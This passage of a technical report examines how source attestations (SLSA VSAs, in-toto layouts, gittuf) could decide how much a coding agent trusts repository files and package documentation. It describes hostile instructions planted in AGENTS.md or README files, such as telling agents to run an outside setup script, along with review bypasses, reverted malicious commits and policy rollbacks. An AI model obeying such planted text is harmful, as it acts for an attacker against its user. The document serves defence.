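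The user also has to choose the expected values. One option in the specification is trust on first use, in which the verifier accepts the first statement it sees and raises an alert if a later one differs. This is convenient, but an agent often opens a repository for the first time just before working on it, so the first statement would go unchecked. The other option is for the project to publish the expected values through an authenticated channel, with some protection against one person changing them alone. For a few important repositories, a user could write the values down.

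### How a statement expresses Level 4

The specification is inconsistent about the last field. The source requirements page defines Level 4 but lists only Levels 0 to 3 as allowed in a VSA. The VSA format page gives SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4 as an example of a valid value.

Software also differs in the levels it defines. Version 0.6.3 of SLSA's own source-tool includes a package with a constant for Level 4, according to the package's documentation (pkg.go.dev, *slsa*, 2025). A separate Go package for verifying SLSA source provenance, at version 0.38.2 in June 2026, defines levels only up to 3, which it describes as the numeric ceiling. This mismatch could lead a verifier to reject a Level 4 statement as malformed. Rejecting it is safe but unhelpful, particularly for a user who asked only for Level 3, which Level 4 implies.

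The spelling of the level can vary too. A demonstration that SLSA published in 2025 records a dependency's level as SLSA_SOURCE_3, without the word LEVEL. A verifier should keep a list of the exact strings each accepted signer uses and what they mean. It shouldn't treat an unfamiliar string as a sign of two-party review just because it contains a 4. If a signer can express only Level 3, a project might add its own property for review, but the user would then have to trust the project's definition instead of SLSA's.

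### From one file to the attested commit

The statement names a commit, whereas the agent reads a file. Git connects them with hashes, much as the transparency log does with its entries. Git stores the contents of each file as a blob, each directory as a tree that lists names and hashes, and each snapshot as a commit that points to the top-level tree. Leaving out some formatting, the calculation for AGENTS.md is:

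```
blob    = H("blob", size, contents of AGENTS.md)
tree    = H("tree", size, list of: file mode, name, hash)
commit  = H("commit", size, tree hash, parent commits, author, committer, message)
```

To check the file, the verifier works down from the attested commit:

1. It hashes the commit object and compares the result with the digest in the VSA.
2. It reads the tree's hash from the commit, then hashes the tree object to confirm that it matches.
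3. It finds AGENTS.md in the tree's list and reads the hash next to it.
4. It hashes the contents that the agent is about to read, in Git's blob format, and compares the two.

A file in a subdirectory needs one more tree for each directory. Any edit to AGENTS.md makes the fourth comparison fail. The tree also contains the file's name, so this check verifies the file's location as well as its contents, and a malicious file elsewhere in the repository can't be mistaken for the attested AGENTS.md.

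The simplest option is for the agent to read the text from Git's own storage, for instance with `git cat-file blob 7c1e:AGENTS.md`. Files on disk are less reliable. Git may convert line endings when it writes a file to disk, so the bytes can differ even if nobody edited the file. `git status` can also miss a real edit if someone has told Git to assume that the file is unchanged.

Most Git repositories still use SHA-1. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so Git uses a version of SHA-1 that detects the known attack. SLSA allows a VSA to include additional digests of the revision's contents, which would reduce the reliance on SHA-1 if the verifier also checked them.

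The hash tree doesn't cover all the text in the agent's working directory. It leaves out edits made since the commit and untracked files, such as downloaded packages, test output and a developer's private notes. Symbolic links and submodules are less obvious gaps. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file. Git stores only the path, so a tracked link called README could lead to untracked text. A submodule is another repository placed inside the first, and the tree contains only the hash of one of its commits. The submodule's files need a statement from their own repository.

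A commit's hash covers its message. An agent that runs `git log` to find when a bug appeared will read many commit messages. The VSA ties the latest message to the latest commit, but a reviewer focused on the changed files may have paid little attention to the message.

### What source-tool checks

source-tool is the SLSA project's proof of concept for GitHub. It needs no changes to GitHub itself, because it reads the protection rules that GitHub already enforces and signs statements about them. SLSA's mapping of the tool to the requirements dates from June 2025 and describes these controls:

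| Control | What source-tool looks for on GitHub |
|---|---|
| CONTINUITY_ENFORCED | Rules that stop anyone from deleting the branch or rewriting its history |
| TAG_HYGIENE | Rules that stop anyone from moving or deleting tags |
| REVIEW_ENFORCED | Pull requests with at least one approval, plus rules on who approves and when |
| GH_REQUIRED_CHECK_… | Checks that the project requires, such as tests |

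A project first submits a policy. The documentation on pkg.go.dev shows that the policy lists each protected branch, its target level, whether it requires review, and a "since" date by which all required controls must have been active. The tool fetches policies from a central repository run by SLSA, so a change to tidecast's policy would be recorded outside tidecast. After each push, a shared GitHub workflow records who made the change, the previous and current commits, the active controls and the time. It then compares this provenance with the policy and signs a VSA.

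Each piece of provenance also carries the start date of every control. The rule for a control is roughly:

```
if the previous commit's provenance shows the control as active:
    keep the old start date
otherwise:
    start again from now
```

This is how the tool implements continuity, which means that a control has been enforced without a break since a stated revision. If Ada switches off review in April and restores it in May, the provenance should show a start date in May. A policy that gives February as the start date would then no longer match, and the branch should lose its level until the maintainers change the date in the central repository.

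source-tool stores both kinds of attestation in git notes, which are annotations that Git attaches to a commit without changing its hash. An agent therefore has a predictable place to look, which SLSA's general guidance doesn't yet provide. An ordinary `git clone` doesn't download notes, so the agent has to request them. Someone with write access to the repository could delete a note, but the commit would then simply have no VSA, which counts as Level 0.

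The mapping describes the first release candidate of version 1.2, which required source provenance only from Level 3. The final version requires it from Level 2, although its pages on verifying source and on assessing source control systems still give Level 3. A tool that follows the candidate could therefore issue a Level 2 statement without any provenance behind it. An agent that needs to know which accounts changed a file should request the provenance itself.

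SLSA advises considering attacks by contributors, maintainers and administrators of the source control system. source-tool handles contributors well, since they can't change GitHub's rules. Maintainers are harder to restrain because GitHub lets a project exempt certain accounts from its rules. The recommended setup for source-tool includes a dedicated exempt account for removing content the project can't legally keep. According to SLSA's mapping, no technical control limits the exemption to that purpose. Someone using the account could probably push a change without review while the rules still appeared active.

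A user of source-tool has to trust GitHub and whoever controls SLSA's shared workflow. An attacker who took over that workflow could issue false statements about every project that uses it. SLSA accepts this concentration of trust because a few platforms are easier to examine than thousands of projects. Its VSA guidance warns that a VSA offers no protection if the verifier is compromised.

### A release process that depends on the result

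A guest post published by SLSA (2025) shows a program reading these statements automatically. The project, Fritoto, is a working joke that attests whether someone built a piece of software on a Friday. Before its release workflow does anything else, it runs AMPEL, an open-source policy engine, on the commit that it is about to release. The step has four main inputs:

```
subject     the hash of the commit
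policy      a shared policy that requires Source Level 3
collector   the git notes attached to that commit
signer      slsa-framework/source-actions/.github/workflows/
            compute_slsa_source.yml@refs/heads/main
```

If the VSA is missing, comes from a different signer or shows too low a level, the release stops. An agent could run nearly the same check when it downloads a repository, but lower the files' trust label instead of stopping. This release check is the closest existing model for what an agent needs, and it suggests that the software would not be very hard to write.

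A user should tighten the example before copying it. The step doesn't pass an expected branch to the policy. It also takes the latest version of both the policy and the program that applies it, so whoever controls the repositories that host them could weaken the check without changing Fritoto. The post says that projects can sign AMPEL policies, and that the demonstration leaves them unsigned so readers can see the code more easily.

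The sample configuration in SLSA's specification names an older repository, slsa-source-poc, at a version tag as the expected signer, while Fritoto's workflow uses source-actions at the main branch. A user who copied the sample would reject Fritoto's genuine statements.

### When one approval lets a stranger's text in

source-tool's review control is weaker than the rule it is supposed to represent. In the June 2025 mapping, the control requires at least one approval, cancels old approvals after a new push, and requires approval of the most recent push. It also requires a review from the code owners, the people whom a project has listed as responsible for particular files. SLSA presents these settings as intended to meet the two-party requirement.

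The GitHub settings satisfy the two-party rule for a change by Ada, because Ben has to approve it, but not for a stranger's pull request. If a stranger adds a paragraph to AGENTS.md and Ada approves it, two people have taken part but only one of them is trusted. The specification accepts an outsider's change only when two trusted people have reviewed it, so the fault is in how the tool translates the rule into GitHub settings.

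The gap also helps an attacker who has stolen one maintainer's account, such as Ada's. The attacker could open a pull request from a throwaway account and approve it with the stolen one. SLSA makes the project responsible for ensuring that nobody controls more than one account with review privileges, but that doesn't prevent this attack because the throwaway account needs no privileges.

Raising the number of approvals to two creates a different problem for small projects, because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests:

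| Author of the change | SLSA's rule | One approval required | Two approvals required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ben approves | Ben approves | Blocked, as only Ben can approve |
| The stranger | Ada and Ben approve | Ada or Ben alone can approve | Ada and Ben approve |

A project with three or more maintainers can satisfy the rule in every case by requiring two approvals, but then each change that a maintainer writes involves three maintainers. Tidecast has only two, so it can't do this. Ada could instead resubmit the stranger's change under her own account, which would make her the uploader and force Ben to review it, but that works only if both maintainers remember to do it. A required check that counts the trusted persons involved in each pull request would be more reliable, and source-tool could record that check as a property in the VSA.

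A user who needs two trusted persons can also have the agent treat source-tool's workflow as Level 3 at most until its review control matches the rule. The agent would then ignore the claim about review but could still use the claims about history and enforced checks.

### Text older than the controls

A source level covers changes made after the project adopted it. SLSA states that onboarding makes claims from that revision forward and none about earlier ones. A snapshot, however, contains all the text that has survived from earlier. Suppose tidecast has the following history:

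| Date | Event | What Level 4 covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | AGENTS.md has 40 lines, some from people who have since left | Nothing |
| 3 February | The maintainers switch on two-party review | Nothing yet |
| 10 February | Ada fixes a typo in README and Ben approves | The typo fix |
| 1 May | Ben rewrites 5 lines of AGENTS.md and Ada approves | The typo fix and the 5 lines |

The VSA for the 1 May revision may report Level 4, even though 35 of the 40 lines in AGENTS.md predate the two-party review rule. If one of those lines is hostile, a second person may never have seen it. This matters less for ordinary code, where tests and years of use may reveal problems, but an instruction aimed at a language model can sit unnoticed in a documentation file until an agent first reads it.

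SLSA's wording makes the mistake easy, because the specification describes source VSAs as summarising properties of all the changes that contributed to a revision over its history. Given the onboarding rule, that history can only start when the control began. The VSA doesn't record when that was, though the specification lists the length of continuity as a possible future addition.

An agent can work out the difference if it has a trustworthy start date. source-tool records one in both its policy and its provenance. With the last unprotected revision as `a` and the attested revision as `k`, the following command shows which lines are older:

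```
git blame a..k -- AGENTS.md
```

Git uses a caret to mark the lines that have not changed since `a`. A strict verifier would give the whole file the label of its oldest line, because the agent reads the lines together and the lowest-label rule applies. AGENTS.md would therefore keep the lower label after the May revision.

The maintainers can fix this without rewriting AGENTS.md by removing it in one reviewed change and restoring it in another, so that the second review shows every line as new. Both maintainers would then have agreed to the complete text, and `git blame` would trace every line to a protected revision. This would take perhaps ten minutes for a short instruction file, but it is probably unrealistic for a large body of documentation, where the user would have to endorse individual files or leave them untrusted.

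A lapse in enforcement partway through a project creates the same problem. An administrator could switch off review, push a hostile paragraph and switch review back on. Under SLSA's rules the lapse resets continuity, but a later revision that still contains the paragraph can reach Level 4. source-tool's "since" date would help to expose this if the verifier stored the old date and compared it with the new one. Under SLSA's more general guidance, consumers should reject an SCS's claims unless they trust it to stop administrators from abusing their privileges.

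### What reviewers are asked to check

Suppose a change to tidecast's README has met every condition of Level 4. Ada and Ben both approved the final text, and neither had an exemption. The statement still shows only that they agreed to the change. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that reviews cover at least the "security relevant properties of the code".

According to SLSA's account, two-party review was controversial among the people writing the specification, which explains the rule's modest wording. They had earlier put it off because they couldn't agree. Companies often adopt two-party review early, but projects with one maintainer can't, so the group made it the highest level and kept the first three achievable for small projects. The group also limited the recommended scope of review to security so that reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to debate variable names.

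That compromise suits program code but may not suit text for agents. A reviewer looking for security problems will examine a change to a login function closely but may approve a new README paragraph with little scrutiny. If the paragraph tells agents to run a setup script from another site, it is a security problem, but one the reviewer might not be looking for. The Level 4 rule applies to documentation as much as to code, but the recommendation gives reviewers no particular reason to consider how an agent might act on the documentation.

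SLSA's guide to threats describes a project that requires two-person review for everything except .md files, so an attacker submits a malicious program disguised as help.md. The guide recommends removing the exception. An attacker targeting coding agents doesn't need the disguise, because agents read ordinary text files such as README.md and AGENTS.md and may obey them. A project that exempts documentation from review therefore leaves open the attack route that matters most for coding agents. It shouldn't qualify for Level 4, whose review requirement covers all changes on a protected branch.

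The guide also describes changes that a reviewer can't properly see, such as an image containing a malicious message when the reviewer sees only a binary diff. SLSA recommends that the review system display the image and its embedded metadata. For Markdown files, the raw text may be the better view because it includes any hidden HTML comments.

In another of SLSA's examples, an attacker submits a pull request containing a malicious commit and a second commit that reverses it. The net change looks harmless, but the malicious version stays in the history. An agent searching old revisions for the cause of a bug could check it out and read it. SLSA's solution is to create only one new commit per review, or to review each commit separately. An agent can protect itself by requiring a VSA for each commit it reads, not just for the tip of the branch.

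According to the guide, SLSA does not currently address deception, careless approval or collusion between two trusted people, though a project can make collusion harder by adding more reviewers or more senior ones. Level 4 is therefore fairly good evidence against a single stolen account or a single rogue maintainer, provided that the SCS enforces the two-person rule. It is weaker evidence against a stranger who writes a plausible paragraph and waits for two busy people to approve it. A project could reduce this risk by telling reviewers to treat instruction files as code, or by requiring stricter approval for those files.

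### How many projects publish source VSAs

There appears to be no public count of projects that publish source VSAs, but indirect signs suggest that there are few. In July 2026 ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, still listed source-tool as a proof of concept, with 18 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 27 open issues. Stars are a poor measure of use, but a widely used tool would normally have many more. The project was still active, with a code update that same month.

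Neither GitHub nor GitLab appears to issue source VSAs itself. The evidence on GitHub is indirect. The 2025 SLSA draft that lists code review under Level 3 includes an example that requires a source VSA for a real repository. The example uses the word "suppose" to introduce a VSA that GitHub generated with gittuf, a separate tool for enforcing repository rules. If GitHub had been issuing source VSAs, the example could have used a real one.

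It is easier to find interest in source attestations than published examples. Smith (2025), in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, writes that two-party review became the "gold standard" for production code at SAS Institute, a software company. He doesn't say whether SAS gives outsiders any attestations about these reviews. At Apache Commons, ppkarwasz proposed producing attestations for releases and leaving verification to later workflows. Fritoto publishes real source attestations, but as a demonstration.

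An agent that required a source VSA today would treat nearly every public repository as Level 0, including many whose maintainers review each other's work carefully. Requiring one is more practical inside a company or for a small set of repositories that a team controls, where the same people can turn on the rules, install source-tool and write the agent's policy.

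## Setting stricter rules with in-toto layouts and gittuf

A SLSA source level has the same definition for every project and applies to a whole branch. A team using coding agents on its own repositories may want a narrower rule, such as requiring two of three named people to approve any change to AGENTS.md but only one for ordinary code. An in-toto layout or a gittuf policy can express such rules, but the project then has more keys to manage, and the agent needs a trustworthy copy of the rules.

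### How an in-toto layout works

The attestation format that SLSA uses is the newer part of in-toto, whose original design checks a whole sequence of steps. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) argued that securing each step separately leaves gaps between them. In one of its examples, every package in a Linux Mint disk image was signed, but attackers who had broken into a web server still sent users to a modified image.

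With in-toto, the project owner signs a layout, a file that lists the steps the software must go through. For each step, the layout gives the keys that may sign, a threshold (the number of signers who must report the same result) and artifact rules, which restrict the files involved. Whoever performs a step signs a record called link metadata, or a link. It contains the hashes of the step's input files (materials) and output files (products), the command and its exit status.

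Artifact rules work much like firewall rules. CREATE, MODIFY and DELETE define what a step may do to a file, while ALLOW and DISALLOW permit or forbid files by name. MATCH requires a file to have the same hash as the corresponding file in another step. Each list should end with DISALLOW *, which rejects any file that no earlier rule covered.

The verifier then works through four checks:

1. The project owner's key signed the layout, and the layout has not expired.
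2. Each step has enough links with valid signatures from the listed keys.
3. The files in the links satisfy the artifact rules.
4. Any inspections succeed. An inspection is a command that the verifier itself runs on the delivered files, such as unpacking an archive to compare its contents with the source.

Inspections let whoever signs the layout choose commands that run on the user's machine, so a coding agent's verifier should run only the inspections that the user has approved.

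### A layout for tidecast

Suppose a third maintainer, Cleo, joins Ada and Ben. The three want two reviews for every change, and an automated merge bot, whose key none of them can use, updates the main branch. In plain notation, with names in place of public keys, their layout could be:

```
layout    signed by the project key, expires 2027-01-31

author    signers    Ada, Ben, Cleo      threshold 1
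          products   ALLOW *

review    signers    Ada, Ben, Cleo      threshold 2
          materials  MATCH * WITH PRODUCTS FROM author
                     DISALLOW *

merge     signers    merge-bot           threshold 1
          materials  MATCH * WITH MATERIALS FROM review
                     DISALLOW *
          products   MATCH * WITH MATERIALS FROM review
                     DISALLOW *
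```

In the passing change, Ada rewrites the testing instructions in AGENTS.md, Ben and Cleo review her text, and the bot merges it. The failing change starts the same way, but after both reviews Ada adds a line telling agents to run a setup script from another site, and the bot merges the new version by mistake. The table shows shortened hashes of AGENTS.md.

| Check | Passing change | Failing change |
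|---|---|---|
| Product of the author step | 4b7a (Ada) | 4b7a (Ada) |
| Materials of the review step | 4b7a (Ben), 4b7a (Cleo) | 4b7a (Ben), 4b7a (Cleo) |
| Review threshold | 2 links, 2 needed: passes | 2 links, 2 needed: passes |
| Material of the merge step | 4b7a | e19c |
| MATCH between merge and review | 4b7a = 4b7a: passes | e19c ≠ 4b7a: fails |

Ada can't repair the failing change by signing a new author link for e19c, because the reviewers' materials would then no longer match hers. If Cleo had never signed a review, the change would have failed earlier, because the layout requires two review links and there would have been only one. In the passing case, the verifier must still confirm that the AGENTS.md the agent is about to read has the hash 4b7a.

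The layout has no field that stops authors from reviewing their own work. Ada could sign one of the two reviews for her own change, so only one other person would have to agree, which still satisfies SLSA's two-party rule. For a stranger's change, a maintainer would sign the author step on the stranger's behalf, and two maintainers would still have to sign reviews. Unlike GitHub's approval count, a threshold of two therefore gives the right result in both cases, even if Ada and Ben are the only maintainers.

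### The analysis of past attacks

Torres-Arias and colleagues estimated how well layouts would have worked against 30 supply-chain attacks and incidents between January 2010 and January 2019. The attackers did not use a stolen signing key in 23 of them, and the researchers concluded that in-toto would have detected all 23. The result for the other seven depended on how a project had set up its layout, so the researchers compared three real deployments.

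| Deployment | Incidents it would detect, out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog, a monitoring company that signs its add-on packages | 30 | 100% |
| Debian, a Linux distribution whose packages several organisations rebuild independently | 27 | 90% |
| kubesec, a security tool with an automated cloud build | 25 | 83% |

The kubesec deployment had no thresholds, so one stolen key was enough to forge a step. This is good evidence for thresholds, but the percentages call for caution because in-toto's designers worked them out on paper, without replaying any attack, and assumed each victim already had a correct layout. For one incident, they didn't know whether the attackers had stolen a key and assumed they had.

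The design limits the damage from stolen keys. An attacker with fewer keys than a step's threshold gains nothing, and one with enough keys can forge only that step. But a stolen layout key gives the attacker control of everything, so the project should keep that key offline. The computing overhead looks modest. In Datadog's deployment, verification added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation, and in-toto's files took up about 19% of the package repository.

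### Why an in-toto attestation doesn't imply a layout

The later in-toto attestation framework standardises the format of a statement, but not which statements a change must have or who must sign them. An agent that finds an in-toto attestation for tidecast therefore can't assume a layout exists.

General policy engines now do much of the work that layouts did. Kainan and Hershman describe one of them, Open Policy Agent, which takes structured data and a written policy and returns a decision. For tidecast, the policy might be:

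```
reviews  = valid review statements about this exact commit
people   = signers of those reviews, each counted once
accept if people includes at least 2 of {Ada, Ben, Cleo}
```

The engine can only compare fields that someone else has supplied, so the maintainers would still have to choose a format for review statements and sign the statements. They would also have to write their own checks for any comparison between steps that MATCH would have handled.

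These engines are most established in deployment. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes mature checks in Kubernetes, a system for running containers, where tools such as Gatekeeper and Kyverno control whether a container may run. On a smaller scale, Fritoto's release process uses AMPEL to check source attestations. Either kind of tool could probably check statements for an agent, but someone would have to write the rule that turns the result into a trust label.

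### How gittuf works

Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025) also point out a weakness of layouts for source code in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*: in-toto's verification doesn't cover the cycle in which each change builds on earlier ones. Tidecast's layout can check one change from author to merge, but not whether the previous version of AGENTS.md went through the same steps.

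gittuf is an open-source tool that keeps a repository's rules and a signed record of its changes inside the repository, so users don't have to trust the forge, the platform that hosts it (such as GitHub). *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) notes that a forge's branch rules don't follow a repository when someone copies it. If an administrator briefly switches off review, only the forge's own audit log records it. In June 2018 an attacker took over an administrator's account at Gentoo, a Linux distribution, and pushed destructive code to three repositories, where it stayed for eight to ten hours. The branch rules couldn't prevent this because the same administrator role controlled them.

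gittuf stores three kinds of data in a separate area of the repository, outside the ordinary branches:

- **The policy** lists the trusted keys and the rules. Each rule covers certain branches, tags or file paths and states how many of which people must sign. The repository's owners sign the top-level file, called the root of trust, and can require several signatures to change it.
- **The reference state log** records each push. An entry gives the branch, the new commit and the hash of the previous entry, and the person who pushed signs it.
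- **Approvals** are in-toto attestations in which other people agree to a change before it reaches a branch.

If Ben merges a change that Ada has approved, the approval and the log entry might look like this, in simplified form:

```
approval   branch     refs/heads/main
           from       7c1e...   (commit at the tip before the change)
           to         52fa...   (tree hash after the change)
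           signed by  Ada

log entry  branch     refs/heads/main
           target     9d20...   (new commit, whose tree hash is 52fa...)
           previous   <hash of the last log entry>
           signed by  Ben
```

The "from" field stops an attacker from reusing an old approval to move the branch back to an earlier state. The "to" field contains a tree hash because nobody can predict the commit's hash, which depends partly on the time of the commit.

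A verifier reads the log from the beginning and checks each entry against the policy in force at that point. If the maintainers revoke Cleo's key in March, her signatures from February remain valid. An attacker who took over the forge could add an entry, but it would fail verification without a signature from one of the listed keys.

### The evaluation in the research paper

Yelgundhalli and colleagues examined seven past attacks on source repositories and concluded that gittuf can protect against all of them. In one, attackers took over the GitHub account of a contributor to Top.gg, a site for finding chat bots, probably with stolen browser cookies. They added malicious code through GitHub's website, but the cookies would not have let them sign a gittuf log entry. As with in-toto, the designers did this analysis on paper. The protection also depends on someone running the verifier and having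 the right keys. An agent that checked each repository before reading it would meet the first condition.

The researchers also measured performance on two large repositories, those of Git and Kubernetes, by creating log entries for past changes. gittuf increased storage by between 0.7% and 3.6%. Verification was fast for branch rules but much slower for file rules:

| Pushes verified in the Kubernetes repository | Branch rule only | Branch rule and 30 file rules |
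|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 100 | 2.7 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 1,000 | 22 seconds | 413 seconds |

An agent that needs file rules might therefore wait several minutes when it first opens a busy repository. It could then save the last entry it verified and check only newer ones on later visits. For a project as small as tidecast, the delay would hardly matter.

### A stricter rule for AGENTS.md

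Tidecast's maintainers might want any one of them to be able to change ordinary code, but require two for AGENTS.md, since its text can steer every agent that works on the project. In gittuf's notation, in which the number is the threshold, they could write:

```
main-branch   git:refs/heads/main  -> (1, {Ada, Ben, Cleo})
agent-files   file:AGENTS.md       -> (2, {Ada, Ben, Cleo})
```

The notation allows this. The research paper's sample policy requires two of three people to sign changes to a source folder. It is less clear whether gittuf enforces the second signature. According to the design document for gittuf 0.12.0, last modified in May 2025, the verifier checks a branch by counting the signer of the log entry together with any approvals. For a file, it checks only that the key behind each commit is on the rule's list. Under that description, Ada could add a hostile paragraph to AGENTS.md,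 sign both the commit and the log entry herself, and still pass verification.

The document also warns that the software doesn't follow the described procedure exactly, so the program may be stricter than its documentation. A user can test this by pushing a harmless change to AGENTS.md with only one person's signature. If verification succeeds, the file rule isn't evidence that two people agreed to the text.

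Raising the branch threshold to two would solve the problem, but every code change would then need a second person. The documented checks also allow a more selective arrangement:

```
main-branch   git:refs/heads/main  -> (1, {Ben, Cleo})
agent-files   file:AGENTS.md       -> (1, {Ada})
```

Ben and Cleo can each change the code alone. A change to AGENTS.md needs a commit signed by Ada and a log entry signed by Ben or Cleo, so two people have to take part. But Ada can no longer update main by herself, and nobody can edit AGENTS.md while she is away. Like the first version, this one needs a test before anyone relies on it.

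gittuf's treatment of files leaves other gaps that matter for agents:

- **Files without a rule.** gittuf allows any change that no rule covers. If someone adds a second instruction file in a subdirectory, agent-files may not apply to it, and verification will still succeed. An agent's verifier should therefore check that a rule covers the file before it raises the label.
- **Unclear violations.** When different people have signed the commits in one push, the documented procedure responds to some unauthorised edits by asking the user what to do. An unattended agent has nobody to ask and should treat the question as a failure.
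- **Reversed edits.** The procedure accepts an unauthorised edit if a later commit in the same push undoes it, so a hostile version can stay in the history.
- **Older text.** gittuf assumes that everything in the repository before its adoption is acceptable. The maintainers would have to remove and restore AGENTS.md under the new rules, as they would for SLSA.

### Getting the policy from a trusted source

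A signed policy is useful only if the agent has a trusted record of who should sign it. A stranger could copy tidecast, create a new gittuf policy with their own keys and sign a hostile AGENTS.md. The copy would pass every check because its log would match its policy.

in-toto leaves it to the user to obtain the first key through a trusted channel. Datadog did this with TUF, the same delivery system that Sigstore uses for its trusted keys, and built it into the program that downloads its packages. gittuf offers a choice between obtaining the root keys separately and trusting the ones in the repository on first use. Trust on first use is as poor a fit for agents here as it is with source VSAs. The user could instead record the root keys in the verifier policy, next to the repository's permanent ID. Later changes to the root keys are easier to handle, since enough of the old keys must sign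 the new list.

An attacker might also try to restore an old policy. The security company Mondoo lists a gittuf vulnerability in which gittuf checked a policy against the current root keys, but not that it was newer than the one it replaced. Suppose tidecast's first policy let any maintainer edit AGENTS.md on their own. An attacker able to push to the log could point it back to that policy, removing the stricter rule. Users should confirm that their version contains a fix. An agent's verifier could also record the newest policy it has accepted and reject any older one.

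A dishonest forge could hide recent log entries from the agent. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave this attack out of scope because developers talk to one another and would soon notice the missing changes. That is reasonable for people who work on a project every day, but an agent cloning a repository for the first time has no such conversations. The documented checks also ignore expiry dates, so age alone never invalidates a policy. For an important repository, the user could have the verifier compare the latest log entry with the latest one in a copy the forge doesn't control.

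### Choosing between a SLSA level and a project's own rule

The main advantage of a project-specific rule is precision. A source level can tell an agent that two trusted persons agreed to each change, but not that Ada was one of them or that AGENTS.md had stricter treatment than the code. The cost falls on both the project and the user:

| | SLSA source level | in-toto layout | gittuf policy |
|---|---|---|---|
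| Who writes the rule | The SLSA project | The project owner | The repository's owners |
| Separate rule for AGENTS.md | Only through a custom property | Yes | Yes, but test any file threshold above one |
| Keys or signers the user must approve | A few, shared by many projects | One or more for each project | One or more for each repository |
| Regular upkeep | Platform settings | New layouts when people change or the old one expires | New policies when people change, and a log entry for every push |

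A user who works with 50 repositories might need to approve only one signer of source VSAs, but with gittuf they would have to find and record root keys for each repository. This makes gittuf unrealistic as a general source of labels for public code. It is more practical for a company that already knows who its developers are.

Adoption has been slow more for organisational reasons than technical ones. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* (2019) counted one public case study of a company using in-toto, Datadog. in-toto has since graduated as a foundation project, according to Wiz's *in-toto Tutorial*. Graduation is a good sign for the software, but it is weak evidence of how many projects publish layouts, because many use in-toto only as a format for statements.

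gittuf is younger. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* reports that the foundation promoted it from the first stage to the second on the basis of steady progress and growing engagement. By early 2025 some OpenSSF and CNCF projects used it, including gittuf itself, and Bloomberg was running a trial. The harder problem is that a repository gets gittuf's full protection only if every developer uses it, because pushes from anyone else create no log entries.

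GitHub's merge button causes the same problem. gittuf has an app that records GitHub approvals as attestations, but as of June 2026 the merge still came from a forge with no key in the policy, according to *gittuf a signed log for git refs*. It suggests that forges hold a key and sign log entries on behalf of logged-in users. Until then, maintainers who want a complete log have to change how they merge, which is a lot to ask of volunteers.

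Projects that stay with SLSA can still get some of this precision. Tidecast could add a required check on GitHub that counts the maintainers who approved each change to AGENTS.md, then have its source VSA report the result as a property such as ORG_SOURCE_AGENT_FILES_TWO_REVIEWERS. The user would need no extra keys, but would have to rely on tidecast's definition of the property and GitHub's enforcement of the check. This is probably the better place to start for most projects. The two approaches can also be combined, since SLSA lists gittuf as one way for a source control system to enforce its branch rules.

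## Tracing an installed package back to reviewed source

To fix the clock-change bug, the agent also has to read text from outside the tidecast repository. The documentation for zonemath, the package that converts between time zones, is in a folder of installed packages that Git doesn't track, so no statement about a tidecast commit covers it. To label this documentation, the verifier has to trace it to a commit in zonemath's own repository and then find evidence of who agreed to that commit.

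### The chain for zonemath

Suppose tidecast uses version 2.4.0 of zonemath, which the agent downloads from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The chain has four links:

1. **Package digest.** The verifier hashes the downloaded archive and confirms that the documentation file the agent will read is identical to the copy inside it.
2. **Build provenance.** The attestation about how a server built the package must contain the archive's digest in its subject.
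3. **Source commit.** The provenance names a repository and a commit. The verifier checks that it expected this repository, then fetches the commit.
4. **Source VSA.** A statement about the same commit reports the source level that the commit meets.

With shortened hashes and a simplified layout, the records for zonemath might be:

```
archive            zonemath-2.4.0.tar.gz   sha256: c91f...

build provenance   subject                 sha256: c91f...
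                   repository              tidal-libs/zonemath
                   workflow                release.yml
                   source commit           5d08...

source VSA         subject                 gitCommit: 5d08...
                   repository              tidal-libs/zonemath
                   branch                  refs/heads/main
                   level                   SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4
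```

The archive's digest connects the first two records, and the commit hash connects the last two. If either value doesn't match between the records it should connect, those records describe different archives or commits, even though all the signatures may still be valid.

On PyPI, the second link can contain less than this. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* explains that PyPI accepts both SLSA provenance and a minimal type called PyPI Publish, which records the trusted publisher that uploaded a release. PyPI (2024) notes that when a project uploads from GitHub Actions, the signature still ties the file to a repository, a workflow and a commit. The verifier can therefore find the commit with either type. However, a PyPI Publish attestation describes only the upload, and the workflow could have obtained the archive from somewhere else.

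The third link works only if the verifier knows which repository to expect. An attacker can build a hostile package from their own repository and get truthful provenance for it, as in the SlugFest flaw. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a measurement study of package registries, notes that SLSA allows a verifier to read the expected values from the source repository, as well as to use trust on first use or values supplied by the producer. When tidecast's maintainers add zonemath as a dependency, they could record the name and permanent ID of zonemath's repository in tidecast itself. The entry would go through the same review as any other change.

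The verifier should finish all four checks before the agent installs the package, because installation can run code from the package. A label assigned afterwards may still protect the agent from hostile documentation, but it can't protect the machine from code that already ran during installation.

### The label when a link is missing

The lowest-label rule applies to the chain as well. If each check scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails or has no evidence, the label is:

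```
label(file) = min(digest, provenance, commit, source)
```

Suppose the user's policy requires Source Level 4. The possible outcomes are:

| What the verifier finds | Who could have written the documentation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A complete chain | Contributors whose changes two zonemath maintainers accepted | Trusted, if the user accepts those maintainers |
| The installed file differs from the archive | Any person or program that can edit files on the user's machine | Untrusted |
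| No build provenance | Anyone who can upload zonemath to PyPI | Untrusted |
| Provenance that names an unexpected repository | Whoever controls that repository | Untrusted |
| A commit that is no longer available | Unknown | Untrusted |
| No source VSA | Anyone who can push to zonemath's repository | Untrusted |
| A source VSA at Level 3, with no evidence of review | Any single maintainer, or a thief with that maintainer's account | Untrusted |

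In the first row, text that predates zonemath's review rule needs separate treatment, as it does in tidecast's own files. The row also applies only if the user has decided that zonemath's maintainers may influence an agent working on tidecast. People usually choose a package because its code works, and few have considered whether they want its maintainers giving instructions to an agent that holds the user's credentials.

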